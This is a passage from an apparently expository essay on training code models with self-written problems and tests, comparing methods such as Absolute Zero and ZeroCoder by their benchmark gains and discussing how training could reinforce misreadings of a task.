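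Training on the full set, which also includes the expert-written problems, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on LiveCodeBench from 17.4% to 57.3%. A 7B model scored 46.8% when trained only on the invented problems and 49.7% when trained only on the expert-written ones, which shows that the invented problems were useful. But QWQ-32B, which wrote the solutions, scores 63.4% on the same benchmark, so much of the gain probably comes from imitating a stronger model. The reference solutions also influenced the invented problems, because GPT-4o saw those solutions while writing the problems.

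*CodeScaler* (2026) points out that mutual verification tends to discard difficult tests, because solutions are less likely to agree on them. It still describes the method as more robust than the one used to build KodCode, a dataset for which GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests.

### When the program defines the answer

Absolute Zero, a 2025 training method by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, avoids wrong expected outputs by training a model to predict what programs will output. The model proposes a program and an input, an interpreter runs them, and the model then earns a reward for predicting the output. As in other tasks defined by execution, the interpreter's answer is right by definition. The training needs no trusted problems, solutions or tests.

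This kind of training could make a model better at tracing code, which would help it avoid slips and miscalculated outputs. But it doesn't reward the model for understanding what someone meant by a description.

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the 7B version of Absolute Zero wrote correct programs 10.2% of the time, up from 3.0% for the Qwen2.5-Coder model it started from, and the accuracy of its tests rose from 13.3% to 27.0%. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model wrote correct programs 20.0% of the time, so part of Absolute Zero's gain may come from learning to give an answer in the required form. The 14B version of Absolute Zero wrote correct programs 25.1% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the corresponding instruction-tuned model.

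### What gains on other problems show

Fan and colleagues answer doubts about self-written tests with ZeroCoder's results. ZeroCoder improved all three models on problems outside its training set, as measured by the benchmarks' own tests. With ten labelled problems, it came within about a point of training on trusted solutions and tests, and for Qwen3-4B it did slightly better.

This is good evidence that the rewards were right more often than they were wrong. A reward that usually favoured wrong programs would have lowered the scores, much as training only the programs did. The result also fits the threshold for useful tests, which is low when errors are mostly accidental. Fan and colleagues give an example of such errors, which an interpreter is good at exposing. When asked to group repeated elements of a list, the untrained model wrote a program that crashed, while the trained model's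 program worked and also handled an empty list.

A model's average score can rise even if it does worse on particular problems. If training corrects slips on 30 of 300 problems and introduces misreadings on 10 others, the score rises by almost seven points. Researchers would see the two changes separately only if they compared the programs problem by problem.

The benchmarks also give models little opportunity to misread a task. Most of their problems come from programming contests, whose writers try to specify the required output clearly and usually include examples. Even ZeroCoder's "label-free" version benefits from this, since people wrote its training problems and its prompt mentions sample inputs. In the experiments with Qwen3-235B described earlier, feedback from the model's own tests worked as well as trusted feedback on LeetCode but brought no improvement on BigCodeBench-Hard. Requests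 from ordinary users are often vaguer than the problems in either benchmark. The benchmarks' own tests can also be wrong or too weak.

These results also do not show what happens over many rounds. ZeroCoder trained for 150 steps and CURE for at most 350, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A misreading that becomes slightly more frequent with each update might still be rare at the end of a run that short but become common in a longer one.

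Researchers could look for this directly by choosing problems with a known misreading and counting how often the misreading appears in the model's programs and tests at several points during training. For `sort_array`, they would ask the model for 100 programs at each point and run them on the seven-number list. If the share of programs returning the ascending list grew while the benchmark scores rose, the training would be removing slips and reinforcing the misreading at the same time.
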